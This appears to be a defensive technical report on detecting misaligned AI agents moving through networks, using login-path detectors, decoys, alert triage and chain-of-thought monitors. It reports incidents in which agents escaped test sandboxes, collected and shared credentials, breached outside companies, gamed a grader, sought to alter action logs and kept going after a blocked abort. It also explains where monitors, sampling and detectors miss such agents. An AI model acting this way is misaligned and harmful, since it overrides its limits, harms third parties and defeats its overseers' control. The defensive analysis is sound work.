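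The curve is an assumption chosen for simplicity. It gives the model the same chance of success in the first minute as in any later minute, which is doubtful when wide control takes several steps. If gaining wide control took four steps in a row, each averaging three and a quarter hours, the mean would still be 13 hours, but the chance of success would be about 0.1% within 90 minutes and 94% within 24 hours. A quick response would then help even more than the table suggests, and a slow one even less.

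The 13-hour figure is a bigger weakness because it comes from one case. Even if the curve is right, that one observation is compatible with a mean of about 3.5 hours to 21 days (95% confidence interval). The 11% in the table could then be as high as 35% or as low as 0.3%. The case also became public because the agents succeeded, and similar attempts that failed may never have attracted attention. These odds are useful for comparing one target or response time with another, but a developer should not treat them as forecasts.

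### Tests on simulated and live networks

Researchers have tested models on whole networks, but most tests measured how far a model got, not how quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

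In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of that model finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Anthropic model also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second network that no model had solved before. Nobody defended either network, the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and they started with network access.

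How fast a model expands its reach also depends on how often its attempts succeed. If each attempt takes time *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, a model that retries after every failure needs *a*/*p* on average to succeed. Raising the success rate from 30% to 60% therefore halves the expected time, even if each attempt takes just as long. Ten copies that each have a 30% chance of success would have a 97% chance of at least one success if their failures were independent. Copies of one model probably get stuck in the same places, so the real figure would be lower.

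A limit on compute may slow an agent working alone. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Agents that share notes could divide that work, so a limit on each agent protects less than a limit on the whole group.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on simulated networks. In the faster of two sessions on a company network of about 20 machines with no defender, it took control of 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes. It used default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and exploited no software flaws. When another agent using the same model defended the network, the takeover took 12 hours 9 minutes and the attacker gained control of only 6 machines.

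The researchers then gave the defender's job to a smaller model. It noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus, but the attacker still took over 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes. Faster detection did not contain the attacker because the smaller model responded poorly. It changed none of the network's main passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine.

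On a second network, which represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over when there was no defender. With Opus defending, the attacker took no machines. Opus detected it within 32 minutes and contained it within 48 minutes. The smaller defender also lost no machines, even though it put many of its countermeasures in the wrong place. This was because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which suggests that good preparation can make up for a poor response.

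These results probably overstate how well defenders would do in practice, because the defenders had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator passwords for every machine. Each defender also faced the attacker only once on each of these networks. In a separate set of tests on a 30-machine network, defenders stopped the attacker completely by making every server unreachable, which few working companies could tolerate. Mayoral-Vilches and most of the other researchers work for companies that sell cybersecurity AI or simulated networks.

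*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared several AI systems with ten professionals over ten hours of work in a more realistic setting, a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall. However, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The scoring also rewarded the difficulty and severity of what participants found, so we can infer little from the results about how soon an agent could have controlled the network. The models date from 2025 and are weaker than current ones.

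In November 2025, Anthropic reported a real espionage campaign in which, according to the summary in *BlueSTAR*, AI did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets. People intervened at only four to six decision points, so little of the work had to wait for a person. The targets presumably had their usual defences running, but these figures don't measure how well those defences worked or how long each intrusion took. A misaligned model would not have to wait for human operators, though it would also have nobody to correct its mistakes.

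More recent models are better at breaking in, but the difference is smaller against strong defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. For a developer, this result is a better guide to systems that staff have carefully secured than to a neglected internal server, where the undefended tests are more relevant.

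### METR's assessment, before and after July

A model that gains control of machines can use them to keep running. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, had access to the models' reasoning, and received private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

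METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this meant the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR found them much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering work that is easy to check.

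The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims that lacked solid support and weren't particularly relevant. Neither is a reason to think the agents were less capable than METR found.

In the July incident, about 700 agents attacked another company, far more than in a small deployment. The incident does not fit METR's definition exactly, because OpenAI had started the test runs, but the agents' joint activity was unauthorized and the leaders of OpenAI's security response did not know about it. METR had asked whether agents could hide from an active investigation, but the agents in July did not need to, because OpenAI did not start investigating the renewed activity until 19 July.

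The activity also resumed after a partial clean-up, with agents regaining internet access within two days of the package service's return. A more determined effort stopped it. OpenAI had shut down nearly all work on the model family by 23 July, and it shut down one remaining version on 29 July. This fits METR's conclusion about high-priority shutdowns, but it was an easy test of that conclusion because the agents were trying to pass an evaluation. A model that was trying to stay running might have been much harder to remove.

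METR's assessment also covers only the models of that period. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

### What speeds a model up and what slows it down

Running copies in parallel could greatly shorten the time a model needs to expand its reach. If *n* agents work independently and each needs an average time of *m*, the exponential curve gives an average of *m*/*n* until the first one succeeds. If ten agents each needed 13 hours on average, the first success would take an average of 78 minutes, and the chance of at least one success within 90 minutes would be 68%, compared with 11% for a single agent. But the 13 hours at Hugging Face already reflect the work of hundreds of agents, so dividing that time by the number of copies would count the advantage twice. An agent working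 alone would probably have taken longer.

Agents also follow up on more of what they find than people do. In Lin and colleagues' university test, a professional noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS started another agent on each promising lead and at one point had eight working at once. METR reports that in July, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours. Each step took the group as long as the fastest agent needed, plus the time to tell the others.

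A model's existing access may matter most inside an AI developer. In the simulations by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker received only an entry point and had to discover the rest of the network, while the defender had the documentation and the passwords. An agent that maintains internal systems may have read the same documentation as the security staff. If so, it would save the time an outsider spends exploring, and the defender would lose an advantage it had in the simulations.

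Denied permissions can slow a model's expansion. OpenAI reports that one agent at Hugging Face obtained a machine's temporary credentials and could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. After the 6 July rebuild of OpenAI's own package service, agents soon regained internet access. They also tried to regain administrator access to the service, but did not succeed until 13 July, more than seven days after it came back online. Closing that route did not stop the agents, but it gave the company another week to notice them.

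Failed attempts take time and create evidence. When Opus defended the healthcare and government network, the attacker set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on several simulated networks and found that the models struggled with long chains of steps after getting in. Their results varied greatly between runs, and they left warning signs when the network had defences. Agents also sometimes misread unfamiliar systems. ARTEMIS, for example, reported successful logins when the site had sent it back to the login page.

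A blocked agent may look for a route that nobody mapped. Some attackers in the simulations targeted the platform running the test, so the researchers had to add explicit limits to the attackers' instructions. AISI disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber evaluations, agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Denying an agent access to a system therefore delays it only if the defender also monitors the surrounding systems.

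An estimate of 13 hours is probably too short for a lone agent in a narrow role, because the agent would face each refusal without help. The estimate is probably too long for many agents on a network they know well, since the July agents were attacking an unfamiliar company and spent much of their effort on a scoring check that did not exist.

### A model that moves slowly

A model with a lasting aim might do its assigned work for weeks, keep track of the credentials it comes across, and use them later. Breakout time is then a poor guide to how fast it could spread, because the model chooses when to move. Its reach depends mainly on how long it can go unnoticed.

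Suppose the time until the developer stops the model also follows an exponential curve, with a mean of *c*, and is independent of the model's progress. The chance that the model reaches its target first is

*c* / (*c* + *m*).

Cutting *c* from 100 days to 10 lowers that chance only from 99% to 95% for a fast model that needs 13 hours, but from 77% to 25% for a slow model that needs 30 days. Shortening dwell time from months to days therefore helps a company a great deal against slow intruders but hardly at all against fast ones.

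Moving slowly doesn't by itself protect a model from detection. If each risky step has a 5% chance of leading to an effective investigation, a model that takes 20 such steps has a 36% chance of completing them, whether it takes a day or a year. Patience helps if it lets the model choose safer moments or take fewer steps. That requires stealth, which METR found to be a weakness in early 2026. Stealth may not have improved much since then. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

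Logs can also be deleted before an alert comes. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 90 days and four hours after its agents first wrote a file to the package service, so a company that kept logs for only 90 days would already have deleted the record of that file.

Individual agents cannot wait indefinitely, because their runs end, their credentials expire and developers replace the underlying models. Slow expansion therefore depends on something that outlasts the run. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used material that earlier agents had left behind, and they needed no long-term plan to find it. A developer that watches only individual agents could miss this kind of expansion, so it also needs to search shared storage for leftover credentials and notes.

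## Detecting movement through logins, network activity and decoys

A model spreading through a network, whether over hours or months, has to log in somewhere, open a connection or use a credential, and each of these can leave a record. Companies have long searched such records for human intruders, and the same methods could reveal a misaligned model even if nobody knows its goals. But most of these methods compare activity with what is normal on the network, and agents are changing that baseline.

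### How Hopper links logins into paths

A login record shows which account somebody used, but not who was using it. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Hopper* by analyzing sequences of logins. Their detector relies on the fact that intruders move to get something the first victim's account can't reach, so they eventually have to switch to another account and use it to enter a machine the first one couldn't.

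Hopper processes each new login in five steps:

1. It records the login as a link from the machine where it started to the machine that received it, along with the time and the account.
2. It searches the previous 24 hours for logins into the starting machine, then repeats the search for the machines those logins came from. Each resulting chain is a path that one person could have followed.
3. It works out who probably started the path, usually the owner of the laptop at the beginning.
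4. It checks whether the account changes along the way.
5. If the account changes, it checks whether the path includes a machine that the person who started it has not used recently, for example in the past 30 days.

Suppose someone on Alice's laptop logs in to a shared server with her account, and an hour later someone logs in from that server to a payroll machine with Bob's account. If Bob has not logged in to the shared server in the past 24 hours, Hopper treats this as a clear switch of accounts and raises an alert, provided Alice has never used the payroll machine. If Bob did log in to the server that morning, the second login may be his own.

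Hopper gives these ambiguous paths a score based on three counts from recent history. The first is the number of days on which the rarest login before the switch occurred, and the second is the same number for the rarest login from the switch onwards. The third is the number of days on which any path connected the first machine to the last. For each count, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that were more common than this one, and multiplies the three shares:

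suspicion = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃

A path that is rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three counts scores 0.92, while one that is rarer than 50% on each count scores 0.125. The security team decides how many alerts it can investigate each day. If it chooses five, Hopper raises an alert when a new path scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the 150 most suspicious paths from the past 30 days.

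Ho and colleagues tested the detector on 784 million successful logins at the file-storage company Dropbox, covering 15 months, 634 accounts and 2,327 machines. Most logins, such as those that send a job to a printer, gave nobody useful access. After the researchers removed these and routine automated logins, about 3.5 million remained. Even then, alerting on every connection that had not occurred recently would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month.

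Dropbox knew of no real case of lateral movement on its network, so the test used one attack by the company's professional testers and 326 simulated ones. Hopper detected 309 of the 327, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier detector produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to find the same number of attacks. Hopper ranked the professional testers' attack as the most suspicious path that day.

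Errors in the company's records, such as the wrong owner for a machine, caused half of the 18 misses. The others were simulated attacks designed to be stealthy, and Hopper would have caught them with a budget of 11 alerts a day. The detection rate should still be treated with some caution, because the same researchers wrote the detector and the simulation, and based both on the assumption that intruders collect new credentials as they go. The professional testers' attack is better evidence on this point, but there was only one.

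### Applying login detection to agents

Hopper's basic idea should work for many agents, since an agent in a narrow role would also have to switch accounts to do serious damage. But Ho and colleagues designed Hopper for intruders who make each move by hand, and explicitly excluded malicious software that spreads by itself.

Several of Hopper's filters also treat automated activity as harmless. Hopper discards frequent automated logins and ignores single logins that use approved service accounts or come from user accounts or machines less than a week old. At Dropbox, these filters removed a lot of noise after the security team had checked the lists of automated connections and service accounts. An agent at an AI developer may use a service account, contact the same server every hour and run in a sandbox that started ten minutes ago, so the same filters could remove much of the activity the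 developer most needs to watch.

A developer can replace the filters with a better check, because it knows more about its agents than Dropbox knew about its employees. Hopper infers which machines a person may use from the past month's logins. When the developer assigns a task, it can record which accounts and machines the agent needs, then raise an alert if a path of logins that began with that agent uses anything else. This check needs no login history, so it works as soon as the agent starts.

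Detecting movement through logins also requires a separate identity for each agent. Before the July incident, OpenAI gave many research workloads the same credential for its package service, so a login under that credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads during the repairs of 5 and 6 July. Even at Dropbox, where employees had their own accounts, uncertainty about who had started a login contributed to 19% of the false alarms for clear switches and more than 49% of those for ambiguous paths. This uncertainty often arose because several administrators had recently used the same gateway machine.

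Login paths would be of little use against an agent that maintains infrastructure, because it already has broad access rights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness at organisations where many users have such rights, and recommend reducing those rights first.

Ordinary login records may also miss a model's movement. The agents at Hugging Face moved between systems mainly by using identities rather than software flaws, according to noze, an IT company that summarised Hugging Face's timeline. These identities belonged largely to machines and services, and one had administrator rights over several clusters because of a configuration mistake. A detector would need records from the cloud and cluster systems to follow that movement.

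Agents also make past activity a less reliable baseline for such detectors. When a developer replaces one model with another, the new model may use different tools and contact different machines for the same job. A detector trained on the old model's activity would then produce a burst of false alarms. If the security staff respond by retraining it on the new activity, they may train it to treat bad behavior as normal. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages in the package service by mid-May, more than six weeks before they gained administrator access to it. By the time they gained that access, a detector trained on the previous 30 days of activity could have treated the messages as routine.

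### Newer detectors and a harder test

*CSTS* (2026), a proposal for organising security records, offers one way to make the history more stable. It treats lateral movement as a departure from the past role of a user, credential or machine, rather than as a series of unusual logins. An account might suddenly contact many new machines, or follow a longer chain of connections than its role normally requires. For agents, the role could be defined by the job instead of the individual run, so an agent started this morning would inherit the history of thousands of earlier agents that did the same work. That would help with short-lived agents but not with a new model that does the work differently.

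Other researchers have tried to avoid training a detector for each network. Larroche (2025), in *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, used a small model that others had trained on general collections of facts, with no network data. Such a model predicts which links are likely to exist between points in a graph, so an unlikely link between two machines may be a sign of an intruder.

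The detector divides the records into time windows and compares each connection with two histories, one of everything seen before and one of the past windows most similar to the present. A connection to which the detector assigns probability *p* gets an anomaly score of −ln *p*, which is 2.3 for a probability of one in ten and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The detector averages the scores from the two histories, then refines them by looking for clusters of odd connections, because an intruder often makes several moves from one machine while harmless oddities are scattered around the network. The second history could be useful for agents, since a burst of connections may be normal during a large training run and strange at other times.

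Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, found that this detector outperformed Argus, then the leading specialised detector, on two standard collections of network data. One came from a real network of about 16,000 machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, and the other from a simulated company network built for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the following year Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, retested three widely cited detectors on the same two collections and showed that Argus was much less accurate than people had believed.

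The table gives average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged events that are malicious, averaged over stricter and looser detector settings. The original study of Pikachu, the third detector, did not report it.

| Detector | Data | Originally reported | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Los Alamos | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus | Los Alamos | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Euler | DARPA | 8.8% | 0.51% |
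| Argus | DARPA | 80.74% | 3.36% |

The original tests were too easy. On the Los Alamos data, the tests of Euler and Argus included only logins that used one protocol, which happened to be the one the attackers used. A defender couldn't know in advance which protocol an attacker would use. On the DARPA data, researchers had commonly counted all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, including its ordinary traffic, which gave about 25,000 malicious connections. Larroche checked the records by hand and found 1,359, of which only 249 were related to lateral movement.

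The detectors did even worse when they had to find lateral movement alone. On the DARPA data, they ranked a malicious connection above a harmless one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Network scanning and other preparations are easier to detect than the move itself because they are noisier.

A precision of 0.09% makes the results look worse than they are. Nearly all the malicious logins in the Los Alamos data started from a single machine, and, as Larroche points out, an analyst who confirms one can find the rest by investigating. Hopper's test allowed for this by counting an attack as detected if any of its logins raised an alert. A developer that tests detectors on its own network should count detections the same way but leave the ordinary agent traffic in the test.

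### Rules for known behaviour

Security products also contain thousands of rules for detecting particular actions, such as a program reading a file of cloud credentials. Vendors often label each rule with the ATT&CK technique it is meant to detect, and advertise what share of ATT&CK's techniques their rules cover.

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) compared the detection rules of three commercial products and one volunteer project. They found that many ATT&CK techniques cannot be turned into workable rules. Two products that both covered a technique did not necessarily detect the same threats, because a technique can take many forms and a product may claim coverage with a single rule. Covering every technique would therefore not be achievable, and full coverage would not prove that a product detects threats well.

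A rule also has to run on the affected machine and receive the right data, and somebody has to act when it fires. The security company Elastic compared its existing rules with public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, and claims that the rules already cover the types of behaviour involved at several stages. Elastic sells the products that contain these rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It does not claim complete coverage, and it used public reports and mock data to replay the intrusion through its alert-analysis software. The comparison makes it plausible that an existing product would have raised alerts, but it does not measure how many, or how many unrelated alerts would have appeared alongside them.

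Elastic's most useful advice for AI developers is to watch for outcomes, such as credentials being collected or a connection to an unusual destination, even when an approved agent is responsible. Companies commonly exempt trusted software from detection rules to reduce false alarms. If a developer exempts its agents, the rules will miss everything those agents start.

Other signs are less useful inside an AI developer. Elastic notes that the intruder at Hugging Face repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilled steps with pointless commands. This helped to distinguish an agent from a person, but at a company that runs thousands of agents, it mostly shows that the activity came from one of them. Speed is also less useful there, because an automated job may open connections to 50 machines in a minute whenever it starts, which would be suspicious if a person did it.

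Failed attempts are a more promising signal. Kaspersky, another security company, reports in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days and nobody responded. Security software often records blocked attempts as routine information because the defence worked. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising their priority when their number rises sharply, and notes that legitimate work rarely causes hundreds of failed logins on four systems within ten minutes.

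An agent with a badly configured task might cause that, because it may keep trying where a person would give up and ask for help. Counting how many different systems refuse the agent may therefore be more useful than counting refusals. A hundred failures on the server named in the task probably indicate a wrong password, while ten failures on ten servers unrelated to the task indicate that the agent is looking for another way.

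### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce almost nothing but false alarms if what it looks for is rare. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 1999. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate, which is how common intrusions are.

Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In general, if *h* of *N* sessions are harmful, the detector catches a share *d* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

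share of alarms that are true = *hd* / (*hd* + (*N* − *h*)*f*).

Here the detector raises an average of 9.5 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of the alarms are true. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff need 168 hours to find nine or ten harmful sessions. Detecting every harmful session would add only half a true alarm on average. The detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 105,000 if half of its alarms were to be true.

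A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it passes on 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check, with independent errors | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Second check, passing 20% of the false alarms | 8.6 | 200 | 4% |

The last row shows what could happen if the detectors' errors are not independent. Two detectors that read the same logs are likely to share some errors. For example, a harmless session in which the agent repairs a login system may look suspicious to both. The second check should use different evidence, such as the agent's assigned task or its transcript, and the developer should measure that check's error rate on the first detector's false alarms instead of on ordinary sessions.

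The base rate in the example is invented, and real base rates may be lower. Larroche's version of the Los Alamos data contains 702 malicious events among 370 million, or about two in a million. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless events would raise 370,000 false alarms in less than two months.

An incident that involves many agents is easier to detect. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had independently had a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would have been 99.9%. Copies of one model are unlikely to behave independently, so the real chance could be much lower. But a cluster of related alarms is also more convincing than a single alarm, provided a person or system connects them.

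### AI triage at Hugging Face

At Hugging Face, the language models that sorted security alerts correlated several signals, which the company says revealed the July intrusion. Each signal could have had an innocent explanation, but an intrusion explained them all.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the intrusion, but, according to noze, the priority of the alerts was not raised as it should have been and nobody saw the whole picture in time. noze does not say how long the delay was, but Hugging Face cut off the agents' access about 46 hours after their first command on one of its machines.

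As with OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July, software detected something, and the hard part was recognising how serious it was. Language models may help with that, because they can compare an alert with documentation, past incidents and an agent's task much faster than a person can. This evidence comes from one intrusion, described by Hugging Face, which had reason to be pleased with its own system. The company has not published how many false alarms the triage produces or how many intrusions it has missed, so the system can't be placed in the table above.

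Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it also used language models to reconstruct the agents' actions in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, the company matched logs recovered from the agents' outside base with its own platform's records, and sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The first models it tried refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, on its own machines.

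An AI developer has another reason to keep a different model ready, because a copy of the model that runs its agents may excuse the agents' behaviour.

### Decoys

Defenders can place a false account, file or credential where an intruder might look and raise an alert whenever it is used. These decoys reduce false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. Unlike Hopper, they need no record of normal behaviour, so they keep working when a developer introduces a new model. They also work at any time of day, however fast the intruder moves.

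In the Tularosa study, the largest experiment on human attackers, more than 130 professional security testers took part in a two-day network exercise. Researchers varied whether the network contained decoy machines and whether the testers had been told that it might. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) reported in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* that the decoys hindered the testers. The effect was greatest when the decoys were present and the testers knew about them.

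This is good news for a company that cannot keep its use of decoys secret, although it should still hide their locations. Part of the effect probably came from the testers' doubts about which machines were real, and a model may not respond to doubt in the same way. The alerts apply more readily to a model because they depend only on what the intruder touches.

There is less evidence on AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research put a decoy server on the public internet for about three months. It contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow and a person would probably ignore, and the researchers also measured how quickly each visitor replied. Among more than eight million attempted attacks, they found eight possible AI agents. The result shows that a decoy can help identify an agent, but these were outsiders attacking a public server.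 The study did not measure how often a misaligned agent inside a company would touch a decoy, or how often a well-behaved one would.

OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research network, along with automated tests of whether its controls still work. It has not described the tripwires or reported any results. In the ExploitGym test, use of a decoy placed outside the assigned target would have been a less ambiguous sign than a network scan that the agents had gone beyond their task, because no version of the task required them to use the decoy.

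The main problem with decoys is that harmless agents may touch them too. An employee who needs a particular setting usually opens one or two files, but an agent may search an entire repository and read every file that mentions a password. In the earlier example, ten of a million sessions were harmful. If four of those ten touch a decoy, and one in 100,000 harmless sessions does too, the developer gets ten false alarms and four true ones. If wide searches raise that rate to one in 1,000, the developer gets 1,000 false alarms, and the decoy is no better than the detector in that example.

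The developer can recover most of the advantage by distinguishing agents that only read a false password from agents that try to use it. An agent that opens a file containing the password may only have been searching, but one that tries to log in with it has decided to do something its task did not call for. If three of the four harmful sessions try the password but only one in 1,000 of the harmless sessions that read it does, there are three true alarms for each false one. These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones by placing decoys on its network and reviewing what happens over a few weeks.

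The alarm is a true positive even if the agent only wanted to finish its task. The transcript can help show whether the agent had a lasting goal.

Decoys can also show how a credential travelled. If every decoy credential is different, an attempt to use one shows which file or machine it came from. In July, the agents shared credentials on their message board, so the agent that used a credential was often not the one that had found it. If an agent had posted a decoy there, investigators could have traced it to where that agent found it, and later attempts to use it would have shown how far it had spread.

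Decoys have to be in the right place. Agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI credential store on 19 July. A false secret among them could have raised an alarm as soon as an agent tried it, but by then the agents already had the real ones. A decoy in a less valuable place, such as an old configuration file near the sandbox, gives an earlier warning but is more likely to be found by innocent searches. An agent that already has the access it needs may never touch a decoy.

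The developer should keep the list of decoys where its agents cannot read it, and out of the data used to train new models. Each agent also needs its own identity, or the alarm may not show which one set it off.

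## Detecting misuse from the model's reasoning and transcripts

Investigators of a human break-in see logins, connections and changed files, and have to infer the intruder's intent from them. The developer of a misaligned model may be able to read its intent in its chain of thought, the reasoning that agents usually write out before and between actions. The developer can store this text in a transcript with the agent's instructions and every action and result, a record that employers don't have for malicious employees.

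Models sometimes disclose misuse openly in their reasoning. In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the software that graded their test, and OpenAI reports that their chains of thought were "highly explicit" about it. METR found that the agents wanted to change the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in changing their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read both. One explanation METR offers is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may never have learned to worry about who reads it.

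*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but only alongside other safety methods, because some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. It also warns that developers could lose this opportunity through their own decisions. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused this kind of training in a fraction of its runs. In April 2026 it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, partly to fix the problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

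### Blocking, alerting and searching afterwards

A monitor is usually another model that reads transcripts and flags worrying behaviour. How much harm it can prevent depends on when it reads them.

| Use of the transcript | When the monitor reads it | What it can still prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking | Before each action runs | The action itself | A false alarm interrupts legitimate work |
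| Alert after the fact | Minutes or hours after the action | The agent's later steps | Somebody has to respond in time |
| Retrospective search | Whenever somebody decides to look | Similar behaviour in future runs | It finds only what the search covers |

Live blocking is the only one of these methods that could regularly stop an agent on its first machine, because people cannot investigate an alert in seconds. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor for its evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's coding agent has a milder safeguard called auto mode, which denies a risky action but lets the agent choose another.

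Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been closely monitoring the work in which its problems began. OpenAI had focused its reasoning monitors on internal coding and monitored research workloads less. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling works well against a large group of agents and badly against a single one. If a developer reviews a random share *q* of its runs and *k* of them are harmful, the chance that the sample contains none of the harmful ones is

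(1 − *q*)ᵏ.

A 1% sample of runs would almost certainly have included at least one of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. But even a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a harmful run that occurs only once, as most of Anthropic's incidents did.

### OpenAI's estimate of an earlier warning

OpenAI says that if its current reasoning monitor had been running on the ExploitGym tests, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach came eight days before the alert that eventually led staff to stop the tests, so the monitor would have given the company about nine more days to respond, and possibly longer.

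That would have been enough time to protect Hugging Face, but perhaps not to keep the agents in their sandbox. They had internet access from the first minutes of 8 July, more than three days before the breach. OpenAI doesn't say which activity would have triggered the warning, so it is unclear whether it would have come before or after the agents got out.

This is a judgement made with hindsight. OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what the agents had done and how they had described it. It acknowledges that hindsight also helped its later searches for this kind of behaviour. A monitor that recognises a known incident may do worse on the next one, especially if the agents involved are less open about their plans.

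The estimate also leaves out false alarms. OpenAI has not said how often the same monitor would have paged staff during ordinary hacking tests, in which agents constantly write about breaking into things. If it had paged them several times a night, staff might have treated the page about the incident as routine. A better test would mix transcripts from the incident with several weeks of ordinary evaluations, then have someone handle the resulting pages without knowing which came from the incident.

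Paging staff also does not guarantee that an agent will be stopped. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the right evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' reasoning might have helped the staff decide, because it could have shown that the agents knew they were outside their task. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for pausing activity when staff cannot quickly dismiss an alert.

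### How Anthropic found its four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July and added a fourth in a longer assessment it published later.

All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had internet access by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. One of the systems that installed it leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In four runs of another test, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model gained access to one outside system and stopped after realising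 that its target was real.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could not complete the task and tried to abort. A fault in the test software prevented this, and the agent tried to abort seven more times. It also looked for other routes to the target, and eventually gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the agent used up its budget.

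Anthropic missed this run in its first search in July. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which internet access was possible, and the agent overlooked a set that included this run. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. A search for misconfigured tests is hard to define in advance because the records may describe a test as isolated when it is not.

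The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of agents started by other agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is reassuring, but less so than the number of transcripts suggests. If the search had a 50% chance of catching each incident, it would have found all four just 6% of the time, so it probably catches more than half of similar cases. But Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The first pass also selected for internet access, so it could have missed an agent that misused an internal credential without contacting anything outside. AISI, which used a monitor to count cheating in its own tests,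 likewise treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

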